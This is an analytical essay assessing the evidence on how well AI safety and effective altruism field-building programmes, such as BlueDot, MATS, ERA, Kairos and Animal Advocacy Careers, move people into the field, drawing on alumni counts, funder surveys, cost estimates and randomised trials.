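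Christopher Clay counted a broader range of work as AI safety. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he analysed 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged each case himself without a formal definition, so he calls the result directional. The profiles also included people still doing a fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to leave the field. Clay estimated that about 30 people (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

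| Programme | Share in the field | Who was counted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% | Everyone offered a place | About two years later |
| BlueDot, current claim | 25% | Graduates | Within six months |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | The 46% who replied | Roughly six months to two years later |
| MATS, later claim | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Varies |
| GovAI | 60% | Alumni, number not given | One year later |
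| Clay's nine fellowships | About 80% | Alumni and current fellows | Varies |

BlueDot's 2022 course has one of the lowest figures in the table but some of the best evidence that it had an effect. It is the only one with a figure for how many participants were already in the field beforehand (5%). If most of a fellowship's participants already had safety experience, 80% afterwards might not be an increase.

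### Jobs that came before the programme

ARENA is a course of about five weeks in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. At the end of its May–June 2026 round, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but ARENA reports that all six had their offers confirmed before the course began. A provider that left out this detail could easily advertise the result as 23% of graduates in jobs within four months, even though the course didn't get any of them their jobs.

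Six more participants were in a hiring process, two of them because of the course. In the previous round, ARENA reported that four of 29 participants were in a hiring process, one of them because of the course. Across both rounds, three of 55 participants were in a hiring process because of the course. This undercounts the course's effect, because ARENA surveyed participants on the last day, when most were still applying or only planning to. ARENA expects a fuller picture as those applications are decided.

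Participants in the 2026 summer round thought they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn it at all, rather than speed. If others felt the same, many would never have done those ten weeks of private study, so the estimate understates what the course added.

Kairos (2026) has a count that is harder to interpret. Kairos runs SPAR, a large part-time research programme, and a series of workshops, and it supports university groups. It used an AI agent to search for past participants who now had full-time jobs in AI safety. Staff checked each one and kept only those at organisations they considered committed to the mission, which left around 80 people. Kairos calls this count conservative and believes it was the main reason a large fraction of them work in AI safety, because its programmes reach people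 early and many had done no other AI safety programme.

Kairos doesn't give the total number of people who took part, so we can't turn the 80 into a rate. It expects to accept well over 500 people in SPAR's latest round alone. The 80 also cover all of its programmes, so we can't use them to judge SPAR separately.

Kairos has also noticed people moving faster. It used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to start doing useful work, and now expects five to nine months. This estimate is based on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of student organisers, so it is weak evidence about typical participants. But if people are moving faster in general, six-month results will look better now than in 2022 even if no more people eventually enter the field.

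### One person, several programmes

Many people attend more than one programme, so more than one programme can count the same person among its alumni. In Clay's data, 12.4% of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, 11.1% did another afterwards, and 21.5% had done at least one other overall. The 11.1% figure will probably rise, since recent fellows have had little time to start another.

Of MATS fellows, 15% had done another fellowship before and 7% did one afterwards. For ERA fellows, the figures were 10% and 20%. Clay took this as a sign that ERA feeds people into other fellowships, which surprised him because the programme is so competitive. He thought it inefficient for so many people to do another fellowship. One reader disagreed, arguing that some people need six months to change careers instead of three.

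Short courses add to the overlap. One ERA alumnus said it was highly likely that he would not have had his current job without the fellowship. But according to ERA's profile of him, he had already spent much of the previous two years learning about AI risk, taken BlueDot's AI safety course, organised a similar reading group at his university and written his dissertation on understanding neural networks. ERA may well have got him that job, but he was already heading for the field, and BlueDot could also count him among its alumni who went into it.

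Programmes can also claim the same organisation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, appears in MATS's list of alumni start-ups, and one MATS alumnus wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp lists two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff as camp alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary for Apollo to exist, but anyone who adds up the successes each programme claims will count it twice. For the same reason, we can't add BlueDot's 123, Kairos's 80 and the MATS alumni to find out how many researchers these programmes have produced.

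Kairos is piloting a shared database of participants and job applicants, which people can opt out of. It hopes the database can eventually help track what programmes achieve. A shared database would at least make it possible to count each person once and see which programme they attended first.

### What each entrant cost

BlueDot spent about £440 per student on the 2022 course, or roughly £150,000 for 342 people. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20 credited to the course. If "most of the 20" means only 11, the cost rises to about £13,700 each, which is still low compared with a researcher's annual salary.

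| Programme | Per participant | Per person in the field or newly publishing | Per person credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | £440 | £1,400 (net additions) | £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | $2,900–14,400 (new authors) | $6,000–60,000 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Over $27,000 | Over $34,000 (alumni in the field) | No estimate |

Holton and Yagudin calculated the camp's final column by assuming 100 participants a year, a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and a success rate of 5–10%. The success rate came from much smaller camps and may not hold as the programme expands. The MATS figures include only the $15,000 stipend and $12,000 computing budget, not housing, food, travel or staff. They also assume that 80% of fellows end up in the field, without subtracting those who were already there. If one fellow in ten entered the field because of MATS, these two items alone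 would cost $270,000 per additional researcher. But MATS fellows also do research during the programme, and many presumably start their careers sooner, so judging MATS on new entrants alone would be unfair.

BlueDot's low cost figure also leaves out what others spent. Some of the 123 alumni probably went on to a fellowship costing tens of thousands of dollars before they found a job. The course may have led them to apply, but a funder who paid only for courses would not get 123 researchers for £150,000.

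Whether a new researcher is worth the money also depends on what the field lacks, so a programme could keep producing researchers at the same cost while each one became less useful. Holton and Yagudin used grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to estimate that funding an existing AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. They argued that if money is the main constraint, training more researchers won't advance the field. By its 2025 fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp thought the shortage had shifted to salaries and management. A year later, Kairos had raised $50 million and thought the biggest gap was in generalists, people who can run projects and organisations.

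People also disagree about which jobs count as successes. AI Safety Camp lists alumni at OpenAI among its results, but says it considers those jobs harmful on balance and is seriously concerned about jobs at other leading AI companies. MATS advertises its alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence of success. Someone who agrees with the camp should count some of the entrants in these tables against the programmes that trained them.

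### Research outside AI

ERA once took fellows in several areas of existential risk, so its alumni give some idea of where fellows outside AI end up. In 2023 it profiled six of them. One had studied nuclear risk and later worked for the European Commission on conflict risks and early warning systems. She also joined a research project on reducing nuclear risk, which she thought she would have been very unlikely to do without the fellowship. Another, who had studied disaster risk, was finishing a master's degree and hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk. ERA warned that the six were not representative and that it didn't intend the profiles as proof of impact.

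The nuclear researcher's case shows how hard it is to define staying in the field. She works on preventing conflict, and the fellowship led to more research on nuclear weapons, but someone sorting LinkedIn profiles might well count her as having left because her job isn't at an existential risk organisation. Alumni in AI safety are easier to count because that field has a recognisable set of employers.

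ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a more recent page, lists 27 of the programme's more than 200 alumni, and all 27 work on risks from advanced AI. It gives no overall placement rate, and such lists go out of date quickly. The page lists one person under GovAI, but a profile higher up gives her employer as Microsoft.

ERA has since narrowed its fellowship to AI, partly, it said, because its AI alumni had done so well. It noted that four of the six people it profiled were still working on AI safety. It added that this was little reflection on the fellows in other areas, and suggested that AI organisations offered more chances to people early in their careers than established fields such as nuclear risk. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to place as many fellows as possible. But a junior researcher who enters a field with few openings may be harder to replace, and a placement rate doesn't account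 for that.

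## What people already in the field say brought them there

Alumni studies start with everyone who took a programme and look at what they did afterwards. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, has twice instead selected people who were already working on existential risk, or seemed likely to, and asked what had brought them there. Many credited a student group, and very few credited a structured course.

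### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 filled it in. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes what they said about groups. Staff found people to survey by asking well-connected people in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable from a longtermist point of view, and who had come to their notice since mid-2017. Nobody could volunteer. As a rough standard, those making recommendations should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Respondents received $200 for what was probably about three hours' work.

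About 90% of the people invited responded, so the survey largely avoids the missing replies that make MATS's alumni figures so uncertain. The bias comes from the invitations, because someone who had done excellent work without meeting any of the advisers would not have been on the list, and some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

Respondents rated how each of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places connected with EA, all listed in the questionnaire, had affected their ability to do good. Rose's team converted the ratings into "impact points": 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for anything that had hindered them. A group that helped one person a lot therefore scored as much as a group that slightly helped ten people. Each respondent could give the top rating up to three times. In a weighted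 version, the team multiplied each person's points by a guess at how valuable that person's career would be.

The list had a single item for all local groups. To work out which ones respondents meant, Rose read the written answers of the 155 who had dealt with a local group. These respondents mentioned 66 groups.

| Groups | Share of all groups' points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
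| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These are shares of the credit that went to groups, not of all credit. None of the 34 items received more than 10% of all the points, so the groups at those four universities together received at most about 5% of the total.

Groups did better when respondents answered from memory. Before seeing the list, respondents had named the four factors in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do, and they named EA groups more often than any other item that later appeared on the list. Prompting made a large difference for Open Philanthropy itself, which ranked first or second when respondents saw its name and 13th or 15th when they didn't. Respondents knew who was asking and their answers were not anonymous, so the answers from memory seem more reliable. About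 half of those answers, such as a supportive family, had no clear connection with EA.

### Why four universities stand out

Much of the concentration came from who was surveyed. Rose reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities. For first degrees alone, the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which anyone in the community could fill in. If advisers mostly know people from a few universities, the groups at those universities will get most of the credit.

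The four groups are also older, since some groups at other top universities began only in 2016 or later. This may help explain why their share rises from 44% to 53% after weighting. People who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive, and they are more likely to have been students when few other groups existed.

The MIT results cast some doubt on the idea that the groups made the difference. After adjusting for university size, MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to end up among the respondents. Yet the groups at MIT and ten other universities together received only 12% of the points that went to groups (8% after weighting). Rose took this kind of gap as a sign that the groups at MIT and Princeton might be able to achieve much more. Another possibility is that MIT students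 were entering the field without much help from a group, and that some of the Oxford and Harvard respondents would have done so too.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that running it had drawn them in. Their answers support giving students responsibility, as Yale did when it asked graduates to lead discussions, but are weaker evidence of how groups affect people who only attend.

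### The 2023 survey

The funder repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. Bergal (2026) published the counts in March in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, BlueDot, CEA, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. The table shows a selection of what respondents listed, unprompted, among the top four influences on their careers.

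| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX, technical bootcamps run by Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course (AGISF) | 5 | 2% |

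60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. This figure needs more caution than the individual counts because the team found respondents partly through organisations that do this kind of work, so it was more likely to reach people those organisations had helped. Respondents also knew who was running the survey. Bergal notes both problems and says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published table gives the uncorrected counts.

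Rethink Priorities measured a similar distortion in its own EA Survey. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved in EA. This fell to 53% when respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours were excluded. The same adjustment for the blog Astral Codex Ten lowered its share from 25% to 17%. A correction of that size would leave university groups near the top of the 2023 table, but it could easily change the order further down.

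### Why so few people named a course

The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the online course and MATS were just starting and university groups in some places had been running for a decade. The course's five mentions are therefore not good evidence that it barely worked.

Dividing mentions by participants gives a rough adjustment for size. MATS had about 157 alumni by the end of summer 2023, so its six mentions amount to about 4% of them. The 2021 online round and the 2022 alignment course had about 490 places in total, so their five mentions amount to about 1%. University groups had 82 mentions, which would match MATS's rate only if they had reached no more than about 2,100 people, and they had probably reached far more. MATS may therefore have done better per participant than the groups at the top of the table. But the comparison favors MATS, because its fellows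 were already close to the field and so more likely to be invited to take the survey.

The categories also overlap, since for many students the introductory course is most of what a university group does. Someone who took AI Safety Fundamentals on campus would naturally name the group, while someone who did the same readings over video would name the course. Surveys that ask people to name what influenced them also can't separate the effect of the readings from that of the friends they made. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he joined the Harvard AI safety group's reading group on AI Safety Fundamentals and made most of his close friends there. He singled out being around clever people who planned careers in AI safety.

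People may also forget a course they took early on, or think of it as just one step. Ryan Kidd of MATS completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but did not include it among the seven influences he listed for Bergal. He put his university EA group first, because it introduced him to AI safety and gave him experience running projects. MATS's online reading group came fifth and its research phase last.

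Others described influences that sped up their path into the field. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that having friends in Oxford who already thought about AI safety got her into the subject about six months earlier, which then led to a summer at ERA and a GovAI fellowship. Julian Hazell, who also works there, thought he would probably have reached AI governance eventually without his grant and his GovAI fellowship, but that they made him useful much sooner. Both could accurately list a fellowship among their top four influences, but neither account suggests that they would have stayed out of the field without one. Bergal chose these stories partly to illustrate the case for the work, so they don't show how common each kind of story is.

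### The wider EA community, and newer figures

About 2,000 people answered the 2024 EA Survey, many of them donors or occasional readers with no plans to do research. Respondents could tick everything that had been important for getting involved, so the percentages are higher than in a survey that asks for four influences from memory. 80,000 Hours ranked ahead of personal contacts (45%), GiveWell (34%) and EA groups (31%).

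Groups mattered more to highly engaged respondents. In 2024, 41% of them selected an EA group, compared with 19% of the rest. *EA Survey 2022* found that highly engaged respondents were also more likely than others to have first heard of EA through a group. Some of this is circular, because the survey gives helping to lead an EA group as an example of the highest level of engagement.

The EA Survey's list also includes CEA's online courses, which 9% of highly engaged respondents selected in 2024, compared with under 5% of the others. The 9% is a modest share, but it is clear evidence that some committed members see a structured course as part of how they got involved. Newer members were also more likely than longer-standing ones to credit the courses with helping them do good in the past year.

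The same survey gives some idea of how many people arrive without anyone recruiting them. Researchers read about 1,200 descriptions of how people first heard of EA and attributed 31% to active outreach, such as an advertisement or a group's event, and 24% to passive outreach, such as stumbling on a book by someone in the movement. The other 45% involved neither, and many of these people had heard of EA from a friend.

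No later edition of the funder's survey has appeared. A repeat in 2026 would probably give different results, because BlueDot and MATS have grown so much that they would surely get more mentions than in 2023, even if neither had become better at changing people's careers.

### From "a quarter of researchers" to a success rate

In the survey, 25% of people in the field credited a university group with bringing them there. This figure doesn't show what share of a group's attendees become researchers, which an organiser needs to know when deciding whether to start one.

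Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 250 of them credit a university group. Suppose also that 150 of the 250 would have entered anyway, so that groups added 100 people. The success rate then depends entirely on how many people have ever attended:

| People who ever attended a group | Became researchers and credit the group | Became researchers because of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10% | 4% |
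| 25,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% |

A survey of the 1,000 researchers would report 25% in every row. Neither of the funder's surveys counted people who came to a few meetings and then chose an unrelated career, such as banking. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the 2020 data primarily a set of success stories and adds that the survey would miss anyone a group had put off altogether.

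The share of surveyed researchers who credit a group can rise even while a smaller share of attendees become researchers. Suppose 25,000 people have attended groups and 250 of them are now researchers, in a field of 1,000. Groups then expand until 120,000 people have attended and 600 of them are researchers, in a field of 1,500. The share of researchers who credit a group has risen from 25% to 40%, but the share of attendees who became researchers has fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

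In a small community, attending a group is poor evidence that the group influenced someone. In 2020, 155 of the 217 respondents (71%) had had some contact with a local group. But if nearly everyone interested in existential risk attends a meeting at some point, most researchers will have attended one whether or not the meetings changed anyone's mind.

The surveys are still useful for ruling things out. If nobody in a sample of 329 had named a university group, it would be hard to argue that groups were a major source of researchers. Rose's team had also thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered over 100 times more than the rest, but the best of the 34 items scored only about 40 times as many points as the worst. This supports funding a range of projects, although staff had chosen items they already thought worth asking about and had not listed failed reading groups.

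### The multiplier argument

Bergal cites the 2023 survey in arguing that many people now taking research or policy jobs in AI safety would do more good by recruiting and training others. The argument begins by comparing two uses of a small amount of time: doing the work yourself, or persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their life. If you persuade the friend, you nearly double what you would have contributed over your own career.

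As Bergal acknowledges, this depends on how valuable your own work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you. The survey bears on the second premise. People whom the funder rates highly keep naming the same few kinds of programme, which is fair evidence that recruiters can influence talented people and that career choices aren't too haphazard for any programme to affect. The survey doesn't show how many people recruiters must approach for each one who changes course, which is the number missing from the table above.

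The argument also holds only if the friend would otherwise have done something less useful. One reader had met dozens of people with experience in public health or homelessness who felt pressed to work on AI, and asked Bergal whether the argument accounted for what recruits give up. Another replied that the field needs operations staff and communicators as well as researchers, and that two doctors from public health were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. The two examples show that such moves can work, but a full calculation of the benefit would still subtract the value of the public health work they gave up.

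Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for valuing the direct work and relies on judgement. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was sympathetic but didn't know how many new hires at research organisations could found or lead a training organisation. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to keep doing research but spend more time helping newcomers. This seems easier to defend than having them leave research entirely, since participants mostly come to fellowships to work with active researchers.

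80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. It argues that if BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, a team of seven would have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, a little lower than the roughly 16% implied by BlueDot's own figures for its 2022 course. But 80,000 Hours is not a neutral judge, since it does field-building itself and has the same funder as BlueDot.

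Seven people working for five years is 35 years of staff time, though the actual total is probably lower because the team was smaller at first. Divided among 100 extra careers, that is about four months each. If the true effect were 1%, there would be ten extra careers, at three and a half years each. Even this lower estimate would justify the effort if recruits had decades of work ahead of them, but not if they had only a couple of years.

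### Whether newcomers still have time

The argument therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress. In the comments on Bergal's post, one reader guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, because the systems would improve faster than they could learn. The reader expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and favored already shifting effort away from the earliest stages of recruitment.

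Another commenter objected that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research. The commenter argued that they do the most good by helping others understand what is at stake, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. Capable newcomers would also use AI to make up for their lack of experience, so they wouldn't need five years of training first.

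The first reader accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but thought it still held for many newcomers. Experienced researchers take on juniors partly because juniors are useful to them. If an AI system can do a junior's work, mentors have less reason to take juniors on, and newcomers lose the contacts that lead to other jobs. Someone who knows too little about the field might not be needed to manage a team of AI agents either, since another agent could do that.

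Bergal, who posts as abergal, accepted that short timelines weaken the case for recruiting secondary school pupils, but replied that other people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months for its most promising participants fits this.

Those are impressions of fast starters, and the 2020 survey suggests a slower pace. Its respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015 on average, and Rose estimated that it took another two to four years for advisers to notice them. People can do useful work before a funder's adviser hears of it, so the real delay was probably shorter. There were also far fewer courses and jobs then. Still, the difference matters a great deal if time is short:

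| Time before AI outpaces new researchers | Useful years if a recruit needs 9 months | Useful years if a recruit needs 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 years | 4.25 | 2 |
| 20 years | 19.25 | 17 |

If each extra recruit takes four months of staff time, BlueDot's courses would be worth the effort unless recruits arrive too late to do anything. If each takes three and a half years, the courses would be worth it only if recruits start quickly and the horizon is at least five years, or if the horizon is much longer. So someone can accept the two-year forecast and still favour recruitment, provided it brings in people who need little training. Mid-career professionals fit that description better than first-year students, but the survey evidence mostly supports student groups.

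One commenter gave another reason to hurry. They expected far more funding for AI safety soon, much of it from donors at Anthropic, and argued that the field would then be short of good people to spend it on. Training takes time to set up, so programmes would have to start before the money arrived.

Qureshi summarises advice that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave in May 2026. Todd takes seriously the prospect that AI will automate its own research within a few years, but he plans for several possibilities and outlines three timelines for when AI might outperform people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades. He encourages people without technical skills to help, and describes ways to move into work on AI risk within months.

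The programmes mostly prepare people for AI safety research, the work that the sceptical reader expects to disappear first. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 as fellows in anything else.

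## Randomised trials and comparison groups

Alumni counts and surveys of researchers both require someone to guess what participants would have done without the programme. Organisers can do better by tracking similar people who did not take part. The fairest way to find them is to choose at random which applicants get a place. Those who get a place and those who don't will then differ at the start only by chance, however keen or well connected they are.

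Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC), a charity that helps people find work in organisations campaigning for farmed animals, has run two trials of this kind. One tested a careers call of about an hour, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks.

### A careers call and an online course

AAC launched its advising calls and online course in September 2020 and offered both free. *Careers advising calls and an online course about impact-focused animal advocacy* (Harris, 2020) recommended the course to people new to animal advocacy or to planning a career around doing good, and the calls to people who wanted to talk through their options. The calls were similar to those given by 80,000 Hours. The course taught some ideas from EA as well as animal advocacy, and ended by helping participants write a career plan.

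Before collecting results, AAC registered its plans for both trials on a public website, which makes it harder to change the question later to suit the data. Staff then invited a random half of the applicants and emailed the others to apologise for not being able to offer them the service.

| | Careers call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Turned away (control group) | 66 | 160 |
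| Started | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course |
| Completed everything | 62 | 42 |

Six months after applying, both groups filled in a survey on their attitudes (such as which causes they thought most important), changes to their career plans, steps they had taken (such as applying for jobs), and how much more good they now expected their careers to do. AAC compared all the respondents it had invited, including those who had not finished the nine-week course, with all the respondents it had turned away. People who finish are probably keener than those who drop out, so excluding the dropouts would have brought back the selection effect that the random draw had removed.

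People invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on career-related steps. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to report a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals, and the difference was similar for substantially changing how much they gave or volunteered. They also rated the expected benefit of their career changes 0.48 points higher, about a quarter of the distance between "no change" and "somewhat higher impact".

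The main difference for the course was in career plans, where invited people scored 0.67 points higher. Much of this came from their long-term plans. The gap was about what we would expect if an extra one in five of them had made a small change to those plans, or an extra one in ten a substantial change. Neither service had a noticeable effect on attitudes.

AAC called this tentative evidence that both services helped, although it had predicted larger effects. Rethink Priorities then reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. AAC ran further analyses, which reassured it somewhat that the services had caused the differences.

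The trials were too small to show whether the services worked. If 20% of the control group and 30% of those invited to a call had found a suitable new role, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 25 percentage points, even if all 134 applicants had answered the survey. AAC also tested four outcomes for each of two services. If neither service had any effect and the eight outcomes were unrelated, there would be a one in three chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

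### Who answered the second survey

Missing answers are a more serious problem than the small samples because they made the comparison between the two groups unfair. A large share of both groups did not complete the second survey, and the share was larger in the control group. One reader who had advised AAC on the trials also recalled that the people who remained in the two groups had already differed before they applied, so neither service could have caused those differences.

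Unequal response rates can make a useless service look effective. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people in each group find a new job, so the service has no effect. In the invited group, 18 of those 20 reply to the survey, as do 42 of the other 80, so 30% of respondents have a new job. In the control group, 8 of the 20 reply, as do 32 of the other 80, so 20% of respondents have one. Comparing respondents would therefore suggest a benefit of ten percentage points when there is none. Conversely, if only the most determined of the rejected applicants reply, the control group will look more successful than it was, and a useful service may appear to have no effect.

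The reader suggested a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 for working out how wrong the result could be. In the example, 60 invited people and 40 controls replied, so the analyst removes 20 of the 60 to make the response rates equal. If those 20 include all 18 people with new jobs, nobody in the remaining 40 has one, which is 20 points below the control group. If none of the 20 has a new job, 18 of the remaining 40 do, or 45%, which is 25 points above the control group. The effect on people who would have replied whether or not they were invited therefore lies between −20 and 25 points, provided that being invited didn't make anyone less likely to reply. The reader warned that such ranges tend to be very wide when many answers are missing.

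AAC also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and thought the results were promising for both services. This avoided the problem of missing answers, and applicants had not written their job histories to please AAC. But the follow-up was still short, and someone had to judge which jobs counted. The reader recommended an outside judge who doesn't know which group each person was in, which would cost little and remove an obvious source of bias.

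### What the trials changed

Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC) had spent about 15 weeks of staff time on the calls and 10 on the course. Since the course drew more than twice as many applicants, each call applicant took about three and a half times as much staff time as each course applicant. AAC guessed that a call helped each person slightly more, but that the course was better value. *Program 1 achievements* (2022) estimated that the calls were about half as effective as the course per hour of staff time. AAC therefore stopped offering calls to everyone who asked, began selecting more promising people, and tried group coaching.

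The advising reader thought the trials couldn't support that comparison. AAC had randomly assigned people within each service but not between them, and people who asked for a call already tended to know more about EA than those who applied for the course. A call might look better or worse than a course because different people applied for it.

AAC's later figures reverse the ranking. By 2023, it was interviewing people who had found jobs after using its services. It estimated how likely they would have been to get those jobs without its help and how important each job was. Each unit of impact was roughly equal to a top candidate, who would not otherwise have been available, taking an average job in the movement. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation*, the calls had cost $3,056 per unit and the course $6,335. Charity Entrepreneurship helped to found AAC, so it was not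 fully independent.

AAC had become more selective about calls by then, which may explain the change. The two methods also measure different things. In the interviews, AAC credited the calls with about two-thirds of a unit per placement and the course with about a quarter, and those fractions depend on people's accounts of what they would have done otherwise. People can probably remember an adviser telling them to apply for a particular job more easily than they can say how nine weeks of reading affected them. Interviews are cheaper than trials and don't deny anyone a service, but they rely on guesses about what would have happened without it, which the trials were meant to avoid.

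Trials also have drawbacks besides their expense. AAC had few participants to learn from, partly because it had turned half of its applicants away, even though adding one more person to the online course would have cost almost nothing. It thought an ideal evaluation would need very long follow-up and large payments to keep people responding. A trial probably makes sense for a small organisation only if it has more applicants than places, can track almost all the applicants, and would run its programme differently depending on the result.

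### From animal advocacy to longtermist research

Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC) thought its results weakly supported the spread of EA fellowships. But its course was mostly self-study, while EA courses consist mainly of discussion. Participants spent an hour or two on each online session, took a test near the end, and could talk to one another in a Slack group (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). If regular conversation with a facilitator and new friends is what draws people into EA, the trial's results understate the effect an EA course can have.

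The jobs people are aiming for are different too. One person AAC helped had worked in marketing and communications for over a decade, had been looking for an animal advocacy job for three or four years, and found one at a charity after taking the course. Someone like that already has most of the skills the employer needs. A student who wants to do technical research on AI safety may need years of training, so six months is far too soon to look for an effect. 80,000 Hours found that its most important career changes usually took about two years to appear, which Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* cites as a reason its own results might change.

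About 7% of the people in AAC's first three cohorts started a new paid job in effective animal advocacy within six months of signing up. A trial would need about 460 people in each group, nearly three times as many as AAC had, to reliably distinguish 7% from, say, 3% in a control group. The trial of the course is therefore better evidence of its effect on plans than of its effect on jobs.

The lack of any effect on attitudes matters most for longtermism. AAC's applicants already wanted to help animals, and AAC pointed out that such people may only need to learn which careers are available. Most of the people who entered AI safety after BlueDot's 2022 course were in a similar position. But someone who starts a general introduction to EA caring about global poverty will go into existential risk research only if they come to think existential risk matters more, and AAC's trial gives no reason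 to expect a course to change people's priorities in that way.

### Future Academy's rejected applicants

Impact Academy, an education organisation, compared participants with rejected applicants, so the groups were not randomly assigned. Its first programme, Future Academy, ran from October 2022 to April 2023 for students and people early in their careers who knew little about EA. Participants attended four residential weekends, did a project with a mentor and had six sessions with a coach. Of the 25 people who started, 21 finished. The programme cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per person who finished.

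Impact Academy invited the 30 strongest applicants it had rejected, excluding anyone already heavily involved in EA, to answer a survey. It offered them a $20 gift card, and 14 responded. Ten had done nothing similar to the fellowship in the meantime. The other four had taken another fellowship or a local careers course, joined a scheme for university group organisers, or volunteered with their national EA community.

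Looking only at the participants' survey answers would be misleading. In the survey, 92% of fellows said they had changed their career plans in ways that would make them do more good, but so did 71% of rejected applicants. Many people of this age change their plans within six months, and people who apply to a programme about doing good will often think the change is for the better. Fellows were more likely to say that their careers would do *much* more good, but Impact Academy acknowledged that the gap was smaller than the one in its main measure.

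For that main measure, staff scored each person's expected career contribution as 0, 1, 2 or 10. To score 10, a person had to seem likely to excel and be either looking for a junior job in an area the organisation considered a priority or already doing comparable work there. The fellows' scores totalled 28 at the start and 79 at the end. Impact Academy scaled up the scores of the 14 rejected applicants to represent 21 people, giving a total of 46.5, which it reported as about 40% lower than the fellows' final total.

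The 40% figure contains two mistakes. The fellows' total covers 25 people, presumably including the four who dropped out, and the scaled-up total counts five people with a score of 2 when it should count three. Averages are simpler to compare. The fellows averaged 3.2 and the rejected applicants 2.1, which is about a third lower.

Even that difference depends on one or two people. Two of the 14 rejected applicants scored 10. If one more had scored 10 instead of 0, their average would have been 2.8, and two more would have made it 3.5, higher than the fellows'. Sixteen others never replied, and any of them could have scored 0 or 10.

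The groups would differ even if Future Academy had no effect, for several reasons. Staff had chosen the fellows because they seemed more promising. Staff also knew the fellows personally after six months, but scored the rejected applicants by looking for relevant words in their survey answers and checking four of them on LinkedIn. They had no starting scores for the rejected group, so they couldn't compare how much each group had changed. Rejection may also have discouraged some people who would otherwise have become more involved. Impact Academy acknowledged that its staff were biased and that the assessment should have been more rigorous, and recommended considering a randomised trial in 2024 or 2025.

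Impact Academy estimated that it was about half responsible for three or four fellows reaching a score of 10. If that is right, it can take full credit for the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 fellows, and spent about $115,000 to $150,000 on each. These fellows were looking for a first job or doing an internship, so some may never enter the field. A fairer estimate would also subtract any harm. Three fellows had difficult experiences with an organiser, whom they described as too intense about EA ideas, and became less inclined to engage with the movement.

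### Before and after at Leaf

Leaf runs programmes for talented teenagers who want to work on important global problems. It has plenty of data on them, but much of what is known about its courses comes from surveying the same participants before and after.

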